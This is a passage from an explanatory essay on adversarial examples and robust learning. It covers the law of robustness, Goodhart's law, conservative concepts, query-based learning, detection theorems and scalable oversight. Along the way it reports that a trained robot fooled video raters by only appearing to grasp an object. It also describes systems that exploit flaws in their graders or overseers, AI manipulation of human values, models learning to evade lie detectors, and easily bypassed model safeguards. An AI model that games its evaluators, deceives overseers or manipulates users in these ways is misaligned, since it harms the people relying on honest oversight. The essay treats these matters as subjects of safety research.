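The figure of 154 million also comes from counting every pixel value as a separate dimension. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, and real photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images. Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law still holds with an effective dimension in place of d, roughly the number of independent ways the images vary. They cite estimates of slightly more than 10 for MNIST and about 40 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, but give none for CIFAR-10. If its effective dimension were 40, the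 requirement would fall from 154 million to 2 million.

For MNIST, Bubeck and Sellke assumed an effective dimension between 15 and 150, which gives roughly 1 to 10 million adjustable values. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% with around 200,000 adjustable values and reached about 95% with 3 million. The match is loose, and Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative.

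They also suggested that no robust ImageNet model existed yet because one would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, and the largest robustly trained networks had at most about a billion. This assumes an effective dimension in the thousands. With the estimated effective dimension of 40, ImageNet's 14 million images would require only about 560 million parameters, and networks of that size already existed.

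In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) did not assume isoperimetry and could prove only the weaker bound √(n/p), where n is the number of examples and p is the number of adjustable values in the network. This bound leaves open the possibility of a robust fit with p about equal to n. They add that a network with about a million adjustable values can fit CIFAR-10 robustly. So the law explains why very small networks fail, but it doesn't give a reliable target size for any real dataset.

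The original law is also awkward to apply to classifiers, because multiplying a network's scores by ten multiplies its Lipschitz constant by ten without changing any decisions. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) instead used the average distance from an input to the nearest one that the classifier labels differently. They again found that a close fit with a large average distance requires about n times d adjustable values. In their experiments, this distance grew with network size, but they used ordinary training, and their CIFAR-10 networks classified only about half of the test images correctly.

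### Whether more is enough

These theorems mostly establish what is necessary for robustness, so they don't show that Christiano was right about what would be sufficient. They do weaken one argument against him, because the failure of a small network trained on 50,000 images is weak evidence that a much larger network with far more data would fail. Enough examples also guarantee success in the two-class task of Schmidt and colleagues, but that task is simple enough to solve by averaging the examples.

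Bubeck and Sellke describe a model that meets their size requirement and is still useless. It places a smooth bump around each training example, with its height set by the label, and outputs zero everywhere else. This takes n(d + 1) adjustable values and fits the training data robustly. But in high dimensions, a new example will almost certainly lie outside every bump, so the model will output zero. Their law concerns fit to the training data, and they call its relationship to robust accuracy on new inputs a "fantastic open problem". *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) has since connected the two mathematically, but its results are also lower bounds and don't show that a large network will be robust on new inputs.

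Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, found that whether size is enough depends on the model. They studied the sensitivity of two simplified kinds of neural network, meaning how strongly the output responds to a small change in a new input. In a random-features model, the first layer is random and fixed, and only the last layer is trained. For a wide class of these models, sensitivity grows at least as fast as the sixth root of the number of examples, however large the model is. A neural tangent kernel model approximates a network that stays close to its starting values during training. With a suitable symmetric activation function (the simple function that each unit applies to its input), this model becomes robust as soon as it reaches the size that the law requires.

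Both results are for ordinary training, so they don't show that adversarial training would fail on the random-features model. They do show that making a model larger isn't always enough to make it robust.

More data can also hurt a model that fits every label, including the wrong ones. Wu and colleagues proved that the model's Lipschitz constant must then grow at least in proportion to n^(1/d), where n is the number of examples and d is the input dimension. This holds for networks of any size, because as noisy examples accumulate, some with conflicting labels end up very close together. With 3,072 dimensions the growth hardly matters, since even a tenfold increase in the constant would take 10^3072 examples. If an effective dimension of 10 can be used for d, the same increase would take ten billion. Correcting the wrong labels, or not fitting them, avoids the problem.

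Computing power may be a separate obstacle. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) proves that for a broad set of tasks, if a robust classifier exists, an algorithm can find it from relatively few examples, but may need exponential time. The paper also constructs a task that a simple linear classifier learns easily in the ordinary sense. Few examples are enough to learn this task robustly too, but no efficient algorithm can do so if it belongs to the broad class that learns only from statistical averages over the data. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) describes tasks where even running a robust classifier takes too much computation, although efficient ordinary classifiers exist. In such cases, neither more examples nor a larger network of any practical size would fulfil Christiano's forecast.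 But the researchers built these tasks to be hard, and people recognise slightly altered photographs quickly, so an efficient and fairly robust classifier seems possible at least for images.

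## The view that a strong search will always find new failures

In the 2018 exchange, Yudkowsky accepted that gradient descent, the standard method for training networks, could produce humanlike intelligence with enough computing power, since natural selection had produced it. But he expected the result to have "weird squiggles", places where the learned rule departs from the intended one. In a passage quoted in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, he says the inputs that expose these squiggles look typical of the training data but still "break what we think is the intended labeling".

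He also did not expect that, by the time anyone tried to build human-level AI with machine learning, Goodfellow, the researcher behind the one-step attack, would have a competitive training method free of squiggles that a powerful intelligence could find. He would still have recommended giving Goodfellow a billion dollars if Goodfellow could use it productively. He wrote that more computing power would not remove the squiggles, at least in "bounded in-universe amounts".

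The dispute is hard to settle because Christiano forecast that adversarial training would probably work with enough data and a large enough network, but didn't say how much was enough. If it would take more than the universe can supply, both he and Yudkowsky are right. Yudkowsky's claim is also about the failures a powerful intelligence could find, so a network that withstands every current attack would be only weak evidence against his claim.

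A commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* expects networks to learn squiggly boundaries for complicated concepts, with the squiggles in different places from the concepts' real complications. The commenter's reason is that, in an experiment with points on two concentric spheres, a network learned a slightly wrong boundary even though the correct rule was very simple.

Another commenter replied that many real categories have no neat boundary to learn. Whether a business plan will be profitable may depend on tiny details. Similarly, when an equation has several solutions, Newton's method, which solves equations by repeatedly improving a guess, can reach different solutions from two almost identical starting guesses. This rarely matters for a guess picked at random, but an adversary can pick the guesses where it does. This sensitivity limits what any model can learn, but it's a different problem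 from squiggles. If a careful person can't tell whether a plan will make money, a model's wrong answer isn't an adversarial example in the usual sense.

### Whether adversarial training only treats symptoms

If squiggles come from the way networks learn, training on examples of them may leave the cause in place. A critic of *Ironing Out the Squiggles* argues that adversarial training is "merely patching symptoms". Networks rely too much on fine pixel patterns, and they still answer confidently when those patterns conflict with an object's overall shape. The critic thinks adversarial training teaches the network to rely less on particular patterns without changing this tendency.

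Another commenter answered that networks rely less on fine patterns as they grow. When shape and texture point to different answers, people go by shape 96% of the time. A vision network with 22 billion parameters did so 87% of the time, a record for a network at the time. The critic suspected that researchers had been deliberately correcting this mismatch while they made networks larger, and pointed out that nobody knows which other mismatches remain. The commenter agreed that adversarial examples still exist for such networks, but expected these examples to look less strange to people.

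Experiments can test the claim that adversarial training treats only symptoms by checking whether the trained network also resists attacks unlike the ones in training. If the claim is right, the network should fail against them.

### Why the error has to be small everywhere

A short calculation shows what a search needs in order to be safe. Let V(x) be the true value of a plan x and S(x) the score that a learned model gives it. Suppose the two never differ by more than e, for any plan at all. Let a be the plan with the highest true value and b the plan with the highest score, which the AI will choose. Then

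V(b) ≥ S(b) − e ≥ S(a) − e ≥ V(a) − 2e

The outer steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because b has the highest score. So the AI loses at most 2e by trusting the model. It can lose the full 2e. For example, if e is 1, the best plan may be worth 10 and score 9, while another plan is worth 8 and also scores 9, so the AI may choose the worse plan and lose 2.

The number of plans doesn't appear in this calculation, so a search through a trillion plans is as safe as a search through ten if the limit holds for all of them.

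Training and testing can't establish that a model has no large errors. If developers test the model on a million randomly chosen plans and find no large errors, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about three plans in a million have one. A search through a trillion plans of the same kind could still come across about three million large errors, and a single badly overrated plan is enough to make the search choose a bad plan. The test gives no guarantee for plans of a different kind.

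Labels provide some information about nearby plans. Suppose the error at a labelled example is at most e, and the score and the true value each change by at most K per unit of distance. At distance d from the example, each may have moved by Kd in opposite directions, so the error can be as large as e + 2Kd. With e = 0.1 and K = 1, that is 0.2 at a distance of 0.05 and 20.1 at a distance of 10. Adversarial training on images works at very short distances, but a molecular smiley face is far from any labelled photograph. K can also be enormous, since adding a trace of botulinum toxin to a good burrito makes it deadly.

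A search over plans is safe if the scoring error is small for every plan, but it can also be safe when some errors are large. Suppose each plan's score is its true value plus an independent random error, and both follow the same bell curve around zero. On average, half of any high score is then real, so a harder search still finds better plans. Now suppose that one plan in a million is overrated by 1,000 points, while true values rarely exceed 5. A search through a billion plans will find about a thousand of these, and almost all of the winning plan's score will be error. The safety of a strong search therefore depends on whether extreme scores come mostly from extreme value or from extreme mistakes. Adversarial examples are evidence that networks make extreme mistakes, at least on images.

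The general pattern is called Goodhart's law. It predicts that pushing up an imperfect measure improves the real objective at first but makes it worse beyond some critical point. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives everyday examples, such as measuring test scores when people care about education, or step counts when they care about health. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) studies the law in systems that learn from rewards.

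### The problem of checking

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in the discussion with Shah that developers couldn't tell whether a learned concept matched the human one. Part of the difficulty is that two outcomes close together in an AI's internal representation may be disastrously different to a person, and nobody knows how to write down the measure of similarity people use. Without that measure, a calculation like the one above can't show where the labels stop being informative.

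Wentworth compared the situation to building the world's largest bridge. An assistant who had studied millions of earlier bridges might report that a larger version of a standard design would probably stand. A responsible engineer would still want to simulate the new bridge first, because a record-breaking structure may fail in ways that earlier ones didn't. Wentworth regarded a safety method that nobody could verify as useless. Shah replied that he was making a prediction, not offering a guarantee, and that questions about what will happen still matter for deciding what to work on. Another participant added that verification is only a means to a good outcome and that there might be other ways to reach one.

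Shah is right that a prediction can be useful without a proof. But a good track record is weaker evidence for a learned score than for a bridge. Traffic and wind aren't aimed at a bridge's weakest point, whereas an AI that maximises a score tends to choose plans that the score overrates.

*Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out that no program can search for adversarial examples and report that there are none, because an input counts as one only if people judge that the network got it wrong. A program can sometimes prove that a network's answer never changes within a small distance of a labelled image, but to conclude that the answer is correct, people still have to trust that the image's label is right for every input within that distance.

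### Davis's case that the causes look fixable

Zack M. Davis's *Ironing Out the Squiggles* attributes most adversarial examples to non-robust features and the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. Davis thinks better methods, perhaps with more computation, can probably handle both causes. One reason to think the causes are systematic is that an image made to fool one network often fools others, which may even give it the same wrong label. If these failures were random accidents of each training run, like bugs in hastily written programs, different networks would be unlikely to share them.

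Davis's most striking evidence comes from letting an attacker make larger changes to an image. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on attacked images of handwritten digits and then searched for changes that would fool it. Its accuracy held up well until the changes became quite large, and by then they no longer looked like noise. The attack erased part of the loop of a 9 to make a 7 or a 4, and removed the middle-left part of an 8 to make a 3. People would also give the altered digits new labels. In a later experiment with photographs, attacks on robust networks also changed what people reported seeing.

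This is some evidence against the claim about symptoms, because if the network had only learned to ignore a few pixel patterns, the attacker could have fooled it without redrawing the digit. However, Davis notes that some meaningless pixel changes remained and that other kinds of attack still worked on these networks. Digits are also among the simplest visual concepts.

Davis thinks another failure that early writers on AI safety feared has become less likely. They worried that developers would leave one thing, such as boredom, out of a description of human values and get a universe filled with copies of a single pleasant experience. Programs that learn from data don't seem to make this kind of mistake. Image generators don't leave out the nostrils when they draw faces, although a programmer describing a face by hand might. But a concept with nothing obvious missing can still fail on inputs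 found by an intense search.

By 2026, Davis was more worried about that possibility. *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude's Constitution* criticises the document that Anthropic uses to shape the character of its Claude models, and argues that it should put more emphasis on accepting human correction. Davis accepts that language models have learned human values well enough for everyday products. Training a model on another model's ratings can work better than training it on people's ratings, which would be hard to explain if models only seemed to grasp good behaviour. But Davis doubts that their concepts match human ones closely enough for the match to be "robust to optimization". Agreement between models and people about what is good in today's world is weak evidence that they would agree about the plans that a far more powerful search would find.

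*Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude's Constitution* also gives the opposing case that a model might judge better than any one person. Suppose a correct description of morality took 100 yes-or-no answers, and each person independently got each answer wrong with probability 0.1. The average person would get 90 right, and only about one in 38,000 would get them all right (0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000027). A majority vote of a hundred people would almost certainly get every answer right, and a model trained on the writing of many people might do something similar. The argument depends on people making different mistakes. A vote would not correct an error that most people share, and a strong search could exploit that error. Davis sees little reason to think that human preferences are robust to optimisation either, so the real problem may be running arbitrarily powerful searches, whether a person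 or a model judges the results.

### Whether a search would reach the errors

Squiggles do no harm if no search ever reaches them. An attacker looks for them on purpose, but an AI looking for good plans might never meet one if they are rare enough. A participant in the discussion of fragile values suggested generating the image that a classifier rates as most catlike and checking whether it looks like a cat. When researchers optimise an image to activate part of an ordinary network as strongly as possible, with no other constraints, they usually get noise and meaningless fine patterns. Maximising a score can therefore lead to squiggles even when nobody is trying to fool the network.

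The risk still varies between designs. *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* considers a main system together with a helper model that scores or checks it. The main system is more likely to exploit the helper's flaws if the helper's output is its training signal, or if it understands its own situation. It is less likely to if its goal has little to do with the helper, for example when the helper only inspects the network for signs of hidden goals. The risk also depends on the main system's abilities, including how much computing power it has for developing an exploit.

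*Don’t design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* argues against designs in which one part of a system proposes plans and another grades them, because they encourage the first part to fool the second. A commenter goes further and argues that an intelligent agent would, for its own sake, refuse to search all possible plans for the highest grade, because it could foresee that the search would turn up a plan that fools its own grader.

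This argument works for mistakes that the AI can recognise by its own standards, but not when those standards differ from people's. For example, an AI that counts molecular smileys as smiles has no reason to suspect that a plan to make them is a trap, and may rate it as an unusually clever solution.

Developers could also limit the search directly. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 research agenda, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues discuss systems that don't try too hard. Telling an AI to stop searching when it finds a good enough plan may not work. If its task is to make at least 1,234,567 paper clips with a 99.9% chance of success, the first plan it considers may be to make as many as physically possible, which easily meets the target.

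One alternative is a quantilizer, which ranks an ordinary range of plans by score, such as those people might propose, and picks one at random from the top 1%. This makes any plan at most 100 times as likely to be picked as it would be in a random draw from the whole range. If one plan in a billion in that range exploits an error in the score, a quantilizer picks such a plan at most once in ten million tries, whereas a maximiser picks it every time if it scores highest. The right range is hard to find because a random plan from it has to be safe and the top 1% has to be good enough to do the job.

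### Staying close to approved examples

Taylor and colleagues doubted that adversarial training would be enough. It needs correct labels for many "weird" examples that people may find hard to judge, and they noted that many models still had further adversarial examples after training on a large number of them. Among other things, they suggested giving the AI a conservative concept, which accepts only things that closely resemble the positive examples.

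Suppose an AI has seen 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, and its task is to make a new screwdriver. The simplest rule that fits may accept extremely tiny screwdrivers, which are cheap to make and useless. The narrowest rule accepts only the 10,000 screwdrivers in the training data, so the AI can't make anything. A conservative concept has to fall somewhere between these two. Arbital shows the range with its number game, in which 3, 5, 13 and 19 are the positive examples:

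| Rule | How many numbers it accepts |
|---|---|
| All odd numbers | Infinitely many |
| All odd numbers between 3 and 19 | 9 |
| All prime numbers between 3 and 19 | 7 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 |

This approach is attractive because nobody has to think of every poison. If the five approved burritos are safe, a sixth with very similar ingredients and preparation probably is too. The AI can also be conservative about methods, for example by buying ingredients from a shop instead of building the burrito with molecular machines. If an unusual step seems worthwhile, it can ask a person to approve it.

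Conservatism doesn't guarantee a good result. Arbital gives the example of an AI with a conservative concept of smiling, which produces smiles only on real people who are feeling pleasure, and only by existing means. Such an AI might give everyone heroin, which is far from what Hibbard wanted, but closer than molecular smileys.

It's also unclear how to make a network learn such a concept. A commenter on Arbital's entry suggested penalising the network much more heavily for wrongly accepting something than for wrongly rejecting it. But the penalty applies only to mistakes on the training examples, so accepting a poisoned burrito that isn't among them adds nothing to it. Taylor and colleagues consider another method, in which a network reduces each object to a few important features and the AI makes new objects that match the approved ones on those features. They warn that this network might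 have adversarial examples of its own, strange objects that appear to match.

The same problem arises for conservatism in general. If a powerful search looks for the highest-scoring plan among those that count as conservative, it may find a loophole in the definition of "conservative". Arbital suggests treating a plan as suspicious if it is the only conservative one with some special property the search is selecting for. It concedes that this may be hard to define, since every plan the AI chooses is special at least in having been chosen.

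### Asking when the answer is ambiguous

An AI could also query a person whenever its training data don't determine the answer. Taylor and colleagues use a version of the tank story in which all the Soviet tanks were photographed in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud. A network trained on them should detect that its training data include no American tanks in sunshine, and query a person about one.

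They discuss KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, which does exactly this. The learner keeps a list of all the rules that fit the labels so far. It answers only when every rule on the list gives the same answer. Otherwise, it asks a person and crosses out the rules that turn out to be wrong. If one of the N rules it starts with is correct and the person's answers are reliable, the learner never makes a mistake. It also asks at most N − 1 questions, because each question removes at least one rule.

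The list is hard to choose. If it contains every possible concept for the four-pixel images, 64 concepts remain after ten of the 16 images are labelled. For each of the other six images, half of these concepts accept it and half reject it, so the learner has to ask about all six and never generalises. A shorter list allows the learner to generalise but may leave out the correct concept, and then all the remaining concepts can agree on a wrong answer.

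Taylor and colleagues report that efficient methods of this kind existed only for sets of rules much simpler than neural networks. A version that doesn't assume the correct rule is on the list can need an exponential number of labels, even when the rules are linear. Neural networks are often confident when they are wrong, so their confidence isn't a reliable sign of when to ask for a label. Other methods give a set of possible answers that contains the right one about 95% of the time, but this isn't good enough if a single error could be disastrous.

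If these problems could be solved, the same method would provide a conservative concept. The AI would pursue only outcomes that every remaining rule accepts, and would ask about the rest.

### Declining to answer

A model without human help could still refuse to classify inputs that look suspicious. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that for small changes to an input, detection has a limited advantage over correct classification, even though a detector only has to flag that something is wrong.

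A detector here is a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust on an image if it labels the unaltered image correctly and never gives a wrong label to any version within the perturbation limit, though it may reject altered versions. Tramèr showed that anyone with a detector that is robust up to a limit of ε can build a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust up to ε/2. The classifier works as follows:

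1. Run the detector on the image. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the image, search all the images within ε/2 for one that it accepts, and use the label of that one.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

Suppose an attacker has changed an image by at most ε/2. The detector accepts the original, which is within ε/2 of the altered version, so the search always finds an image. Any image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, and the detector never gives a wrong label within that distance, so the classifier's answer is correct.

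The reverse also holds. A classifier that is robust up to ε/2 can be used to build a detector that is robust up to ε. The detector rejects any image that has a neighbour within ε/2 that the classifier labels differently, so it may also reject some ordinary images. Error-correcting codes are similar. If a sender transmits 0 as 000 and 1 as 111, the receiver can detect up to two wrong digits but correct only one.

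Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed. One CIFAR-10 detector had a reported robust accuracy of 75% against changes of overall size 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, but the best one at the time had 30%. Most of the designers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, and other researchers later broke several with attacks aimed at the detector. Results for methods with mathematical proofs of robustness fit the theorem closely. The best proven detector had 37% robust accuracy at a limit of 8/255, and the best proven classifier had 39% at 4/255.

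Under the theorem, a practical detector could still exist without a practical classifier to match, because the search in step 2 would take far too much computation for a real network. Tramèr thinks this is unlikely to help much, because the construction needs no extra training data, and a shortage of data seems to limit robustness more than a shortage of computing power does. The proof also needs a measure of distance in which the direct distance between two inputs is never greater than the total distance via a third. The usual measure for a sticker placed on an object, the number of neighbouring pixels it covers, doesn't have this property.

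The theorem also has little bearing on edge cases far from any familiar input, such as molecular smileys. The proof doesn't rule out a detector that rejects everything beyond a certain distance from its training examples, though such a detector would also reject many harmless new inputs. An AI seeking a high score would then have to search among the inputs the detector accepts, where small changes can still fool the detector.

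## The view that people cannot supply the labels

Conservative concepts, learners that ask questions and detectors that reject strange inputs all leave some cases for a person to decide. Wei Dai, a computer engineer best known for an early design for digital money, doubts that people can decide these cases reliably. In a comment in the 2024 discussion of *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, Dai said that adversarial training was "merely patching symptoms" and argued that it is unclear how to apply the method at all to an AI that searches for actions its learned concept rates as good.

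For altered photographs, the threat model is narrow and each picture keeps the original's label. Dai pointed out that if the "attacker" is instead a superintelligence reshaping the world, developers may have to assume that it can do anything.

People also can't copy labels from nearby examples. Suppose two hospitals run the same drug trial, but one never tells its patients they are in it. The trials differ physically by only a few conversations, but most people would judge them very differently.

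The alternative is to ask people to label each situation. Dai objected that training needs a great many labels and that people may be fooled too.

### Three ways a label can fail

A label may cost too much to obtain, there may be no settled answer, or the labeller may be fooled.

| Problem | Example | Would more time and money help? |
|---|---|---|
| Too expensive | Does a program with a million lines of code have a security flaw? | Yes, but experts might need months to check it |
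| No settled answer | Should a city flood a valley and move its 200 residents to secure water for 100,000 people? | Not necessarily, because people can agree on all the facts and still disagree |
| Labeller fooled | Is the robot hand in this video holding the ball? | Only if somebody suspects a trick and looks from another angle |

Labelling time is the easiest of these problems to estimate. If an expert needed a day to judge each plan, labelling 50,000 plans (the number of training images in CIFAR-10) would take about 200 years of work. A company could hire 200 experts and finish in a year, but adversarial training needs new examples whenever the model changes. A model that has already learned a lot from text may need far fewer labels, which would weaken this objection.

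Spending more money doesn't settle disagreements about values, and searching for a model's mistakes can add more examples that people disagree about to the training data. Someone who looks for inputs on which a person and a model disagree will find real errors, but also ambiguous inputs on which people disagree with each other. In one experiment, a language system trained only on examples collected this way had less reliable confidence levels, especially on ambiguous inputs. Adding ordinary examples to the training data reduced the problem.

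*AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* mentions a real case in which training taught a robot to fool people. The robot was supposed to grasp an object, and people judged its attempts on video. It learned to put its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

Labellers who are fooled do the most damage when they all make the same mistake. Networks can cope with many random mistakes, and can learn to read handwritten digits from data with 20 random labels for every correct one. The 20 random labels include each of the ten digits about twice, and the correct label brings the right digit to about three, so it is still the most common. But if a trick makes every labeller write "7", the network will learn "7". Yudkowsky has argued that human errors are often systematic in this way, and regular enough for a model to learn them.

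### Trees and values

In the discussion with Shah, Wentworth gave several reasons for expecting networks to learn a humanlike concept of "tree" but not of value. One is that people mostly agree about what a tree is but disagree about what is valuable and even about what values are.

Wentworth also argued that "tree" is a useful concept for making predictions. Trees are similar arrangements of matter, so grouping them together helps a network learn to predict the world. But he thought a model could predict the world just as well without treating anything in it as having goals. Values also depend partly on what people would choose in situations that never happen, and no record of their behaviour contains those choices.

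The claim about prediction seems too strong, because having some idea of what people want makes it much easier to predict what they will do. Shah asked why a system that can learn to predict motion couldn't also learn to predict what people value. But the point about disagreement still matters for labelling. People can investigate unclear cases of "tree", such as a felled log, by checking how far facts learned from standing trees also hold for logs, but they have no similar test for whether the city should flood the valley.

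Language models have since weakened part of Wentworth's case. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, one participant in the wider debate argued that it could already distinguish good outcomes from bad ones about as well as people can. This is a good reply to the fear that machines would have no usable concept of value, but it doesn't help with cases that people themselves get wrong, because the comparison is with human performance.

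Shah preferred an AI that tries to help people over one that guesses their values and then maximises them. A personal assistant can help without knowing everything the employer values. Such an AI could ask before doing anything drastic, so developers wouldn't need to label every situation in advance. Wentworth replied that "helping" still depends on unclear ideas, such as what it means for somebody to want something. The person who gives permission could also be fooled.

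### Whether human values have adversarial examples

In a 2018 essay, Dai argued more fully that people can be fooled about values. Machine-learning systems tend to fail on adversarial examples and on inputs unlike their training data, and Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be different. If AI gave people great power very quickly, or put them in very unfamiliar situations, their values might no longer apply or might give "essentially random answers". Dai suspected that people behave sensibly only in a small region of possible situations and badly in those around it.

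This could happen even if developers succeeded in making the AI helpful. Suppose an AI looks for what a user likes most by proposing thousands of options and keeping those that get the best reactions. In effect, it is searching for adversarial examples to the user's values. It might find a far more addictive kind of video game, or a moral argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive. If developers then used the user's reactions as labels, they would be training the AI to produce more options like these.

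Deliberate manipulation may also be easier to train than protection against it. A manipulator can measure success by checking whether the target's opinions or behaviour have changed. A system that protects people has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and Dai thought it was unclear how to teach it to do this. Blocking all outside messages would prevent manipulation, but it would also stop people from learning anything that might improve their values.

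One reader asked how a person's values could be wrong, since those values are supposed to be the standard. Dai replied that some values are more arbitrary than others. If a cosmic ray hit someone's brain and gave them a new value, that value would seem less like their own than one they had held since childhood. Dai thought random reactions to very unfamiliar situations were closer to the cosmic-ray case.

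Another reader argued that the problem has no solution if people can never recognise their mistakes about values, and that people's values as a whole haven't really failed if they can. But people may recognise a mistake only years later, after developers have trained on the label.

It also matters whether people share the same weaknesses. Suppose a superintelligence arranged one person's surroundings to stimulate the parts of the brain that detect virtue as strongly as possible. That person might find the result extremely virtuous while everyone else saw nothing good in it, in which case a second labeller would catch the error. If the AI instead aimed for the strongest median reaction among 100 people, their individual weaknesses might cancel out, or the AI might find a weakness that most of them share.

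### Whether slow reasoning can catch the tricks

Shah thought the comparison with machine learning was weaker than it seems. He expected people's quick judgments about values to be "horribly wrong" in unfamiliar environments, but people can also reason slowly and notice when they don't understand something. Explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very different from those in which humans evolved, whereas image classifiers fail on pictures almost identical to their training data.

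Some of the experimental evidence that adversarial examples can fool people too comes from quick judgments. In experiments described in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, attacks on robust networks also changed what people reported seeing, but the viewers saw each picture for at most 0.8 seconds. These results are weak evidence of how people would judge a plan after a week of study.

Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning can check each other, and that people feel confused when the two conflict. But both can be wrong in the same direction, for example when someone wants a conclusion to be true. A confident intuition can also override a good argument. Dai thought this check often protects people from manipulation by others, with exceptions such as cults and conspiracy theories, but probably wouldn't withstand a much more powerful search. Reasoning might also take a long time to reach the right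 answer, and might get there only for people unusually good at it.

Slow reasoning makes labels more reliable, but it also means people can label fewer cases. A panel that spends a month on each case may catch most tricks but can judge only 12 cases a year.

Christiano also accepted that some inputs make people behave badly, and that deliberating well is much harder than manipulating someone's values. He thought the remedies available for this problem were quite different from those for flaws in neural networks. For example, an AI could defer to people in a safe environment rather than simply to whoever is using it. Dai replied that even idealised people might not be perfectly safe judges.

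### Help from AI assistants

AI assistants could reduce the effort that careful judgment takes. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike argues that judging something is usually easier than making it. Choosing a smartphone, for example, is much easier than building one. If the same is true of an AI's work, people may be able to supervise systems that are better at a task than they are. Leike accepts that cryptography has exceptions, such as encrypting a message being much easier than breaking the encryption, but doubts that they extend to the tasks people want to supervise. The smartphone example works best for qualities that a buyer can notice, and few buyers could find a hidden security flaw, however long they examined the phone.

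Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods in which AI helps people judge work that they can't judge alone. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides which is right. In recursive reward modelling, people train AI assistants on easier judgments and then use them to help with harder ones. An assistant might find a suspicious line in the million-line program and explain how an attacker could exploit it, so a person has to check only a small part of the code. Assistants could also point out tricks that people would otherwise miss. They can clarify the facts about the valley, but people would still have to decide whose interests matter more.

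The AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI argues in *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* that the assistant can be fooled too, especially when its judgments are used to train the main system. Models trained to predict which text people will prefer still give high scores to some gibberish, so developers have to keep the main system close to its original behaviour to stop it from exploiting this. People can correct the assistant during training, but the main system may find new ways to fool it faster than they can respond. Scalable oversight also fails on any input that fools both the person and the assistant.

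How often a person and an assistant both miss a harmful plan depends on whether their mistakes are related. If each misses one harmful plan in 100 and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in 10,000. If they miss the same plans, the assistant adds no protection. Adding more assistants may not help much, since an adversarial example for one network often fools others. Making an assistant judge more like a person could also make it share more of that person's mistakes.

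Some methods break a hard question into many easier ones, which a model passes to copies of itself. FAR.AI considers this less risky in one respect, because the model has an incentive to avoid questions that are likely to make it fail. But one bad answer can affect all the answers that depend on it. If each of 1,000 smaller questions has an independent 0.1% chance of getting a bad answer, the chance of at least one bad answer is about 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Such a method would therefore need to catch errors before they spread.

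In 2023, FAR.AI's researchers estimated a 20% chance that adversarial robustness would be solved before transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change society profoundly), a 45% chance that it would be solved afterwards, and a 35% chance that it would never be solved. They counted the problem as solved if nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, which is a low bar. If these subjective estimates are right, the assistants that help train the first transformative systems will probably be vulnerable.

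Some newer models are still easy to exploit. When FAR.AI tested the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese language model, attackers with little skill bypassed them in 98% to 100% of attempts. The test measured whether the model refused dangerous requests, not how well it could judge plans, and other models may be better protected. Still, an assistant this easy to exploit would be a poor check on a powerful system trained to win its approval.

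Research published in 2026 also examines using lie detectors, programs that estimate whether a model's answer is deceptive, to help people label answers. A detector could warn a person comparing two answers that the more convincing one may be false. Training on the resulting labels could make the model more honest, but it could also teach the model to deceive in ways the detector misses.

Dai's November 2025 list of neglected AI risks, *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, still includes intentional and unintentional adversarial attacks by AI on people. Dai hopes that future AI advisers will understand such problems even if today's decision-makers do not. Since many of the problems are philosophical, this depends on AI becoming good at philosophy, which Dai also considers neglected. Training AI to do philosophy with labelled examples would be hard because philosophers disagree about many of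 the answers.

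## Whether adversarial examples exploit useful patterns or mere flaws

A small change to a picture of a panda may make a network label it a gibbon because the change adds a pattern that helps identify gibbons, although people can't see it. Or the change may contain no useful pattern and only exploit a flaw in that particular network.

The difference affects how much adversarial training on one image should help with others. If networks rely on useful but fragile patterns, an attacked image with its original label is evidence that one of those patterns isn't enough to determine the label, and this should carry over to every other image where the pattern occurs. If the failures are arbitrary flaws, correcting one may reveal little about where the next one is.

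### Learning from images with the wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that networks rely on useful but fragile patterns, which they called non-robust features. They defined a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number f(x). With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero when an attacker changes every image, within the perturbation limit, to make y · f(x) as low as possible.

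Suppose a feature averages 0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, and an attacker can shift it by 0.2. The feature helps classify ordinary images, but the attacker can lower its average for cats to −0.1, so that it indicates a dog instead.

To find out whether real networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues ran the following experiment on CIFAR-10:

1. Train an ordinary network.
2. Choose a target class for each training image, and use PGD to make a small change that leads the network to give that class.
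3. Label the altered image with the target class. A person still sees a cat, but the label may now be "deer".
4. Train a new network on these images and labels alone.
5. Test the new network on ordinary images with correct labels.

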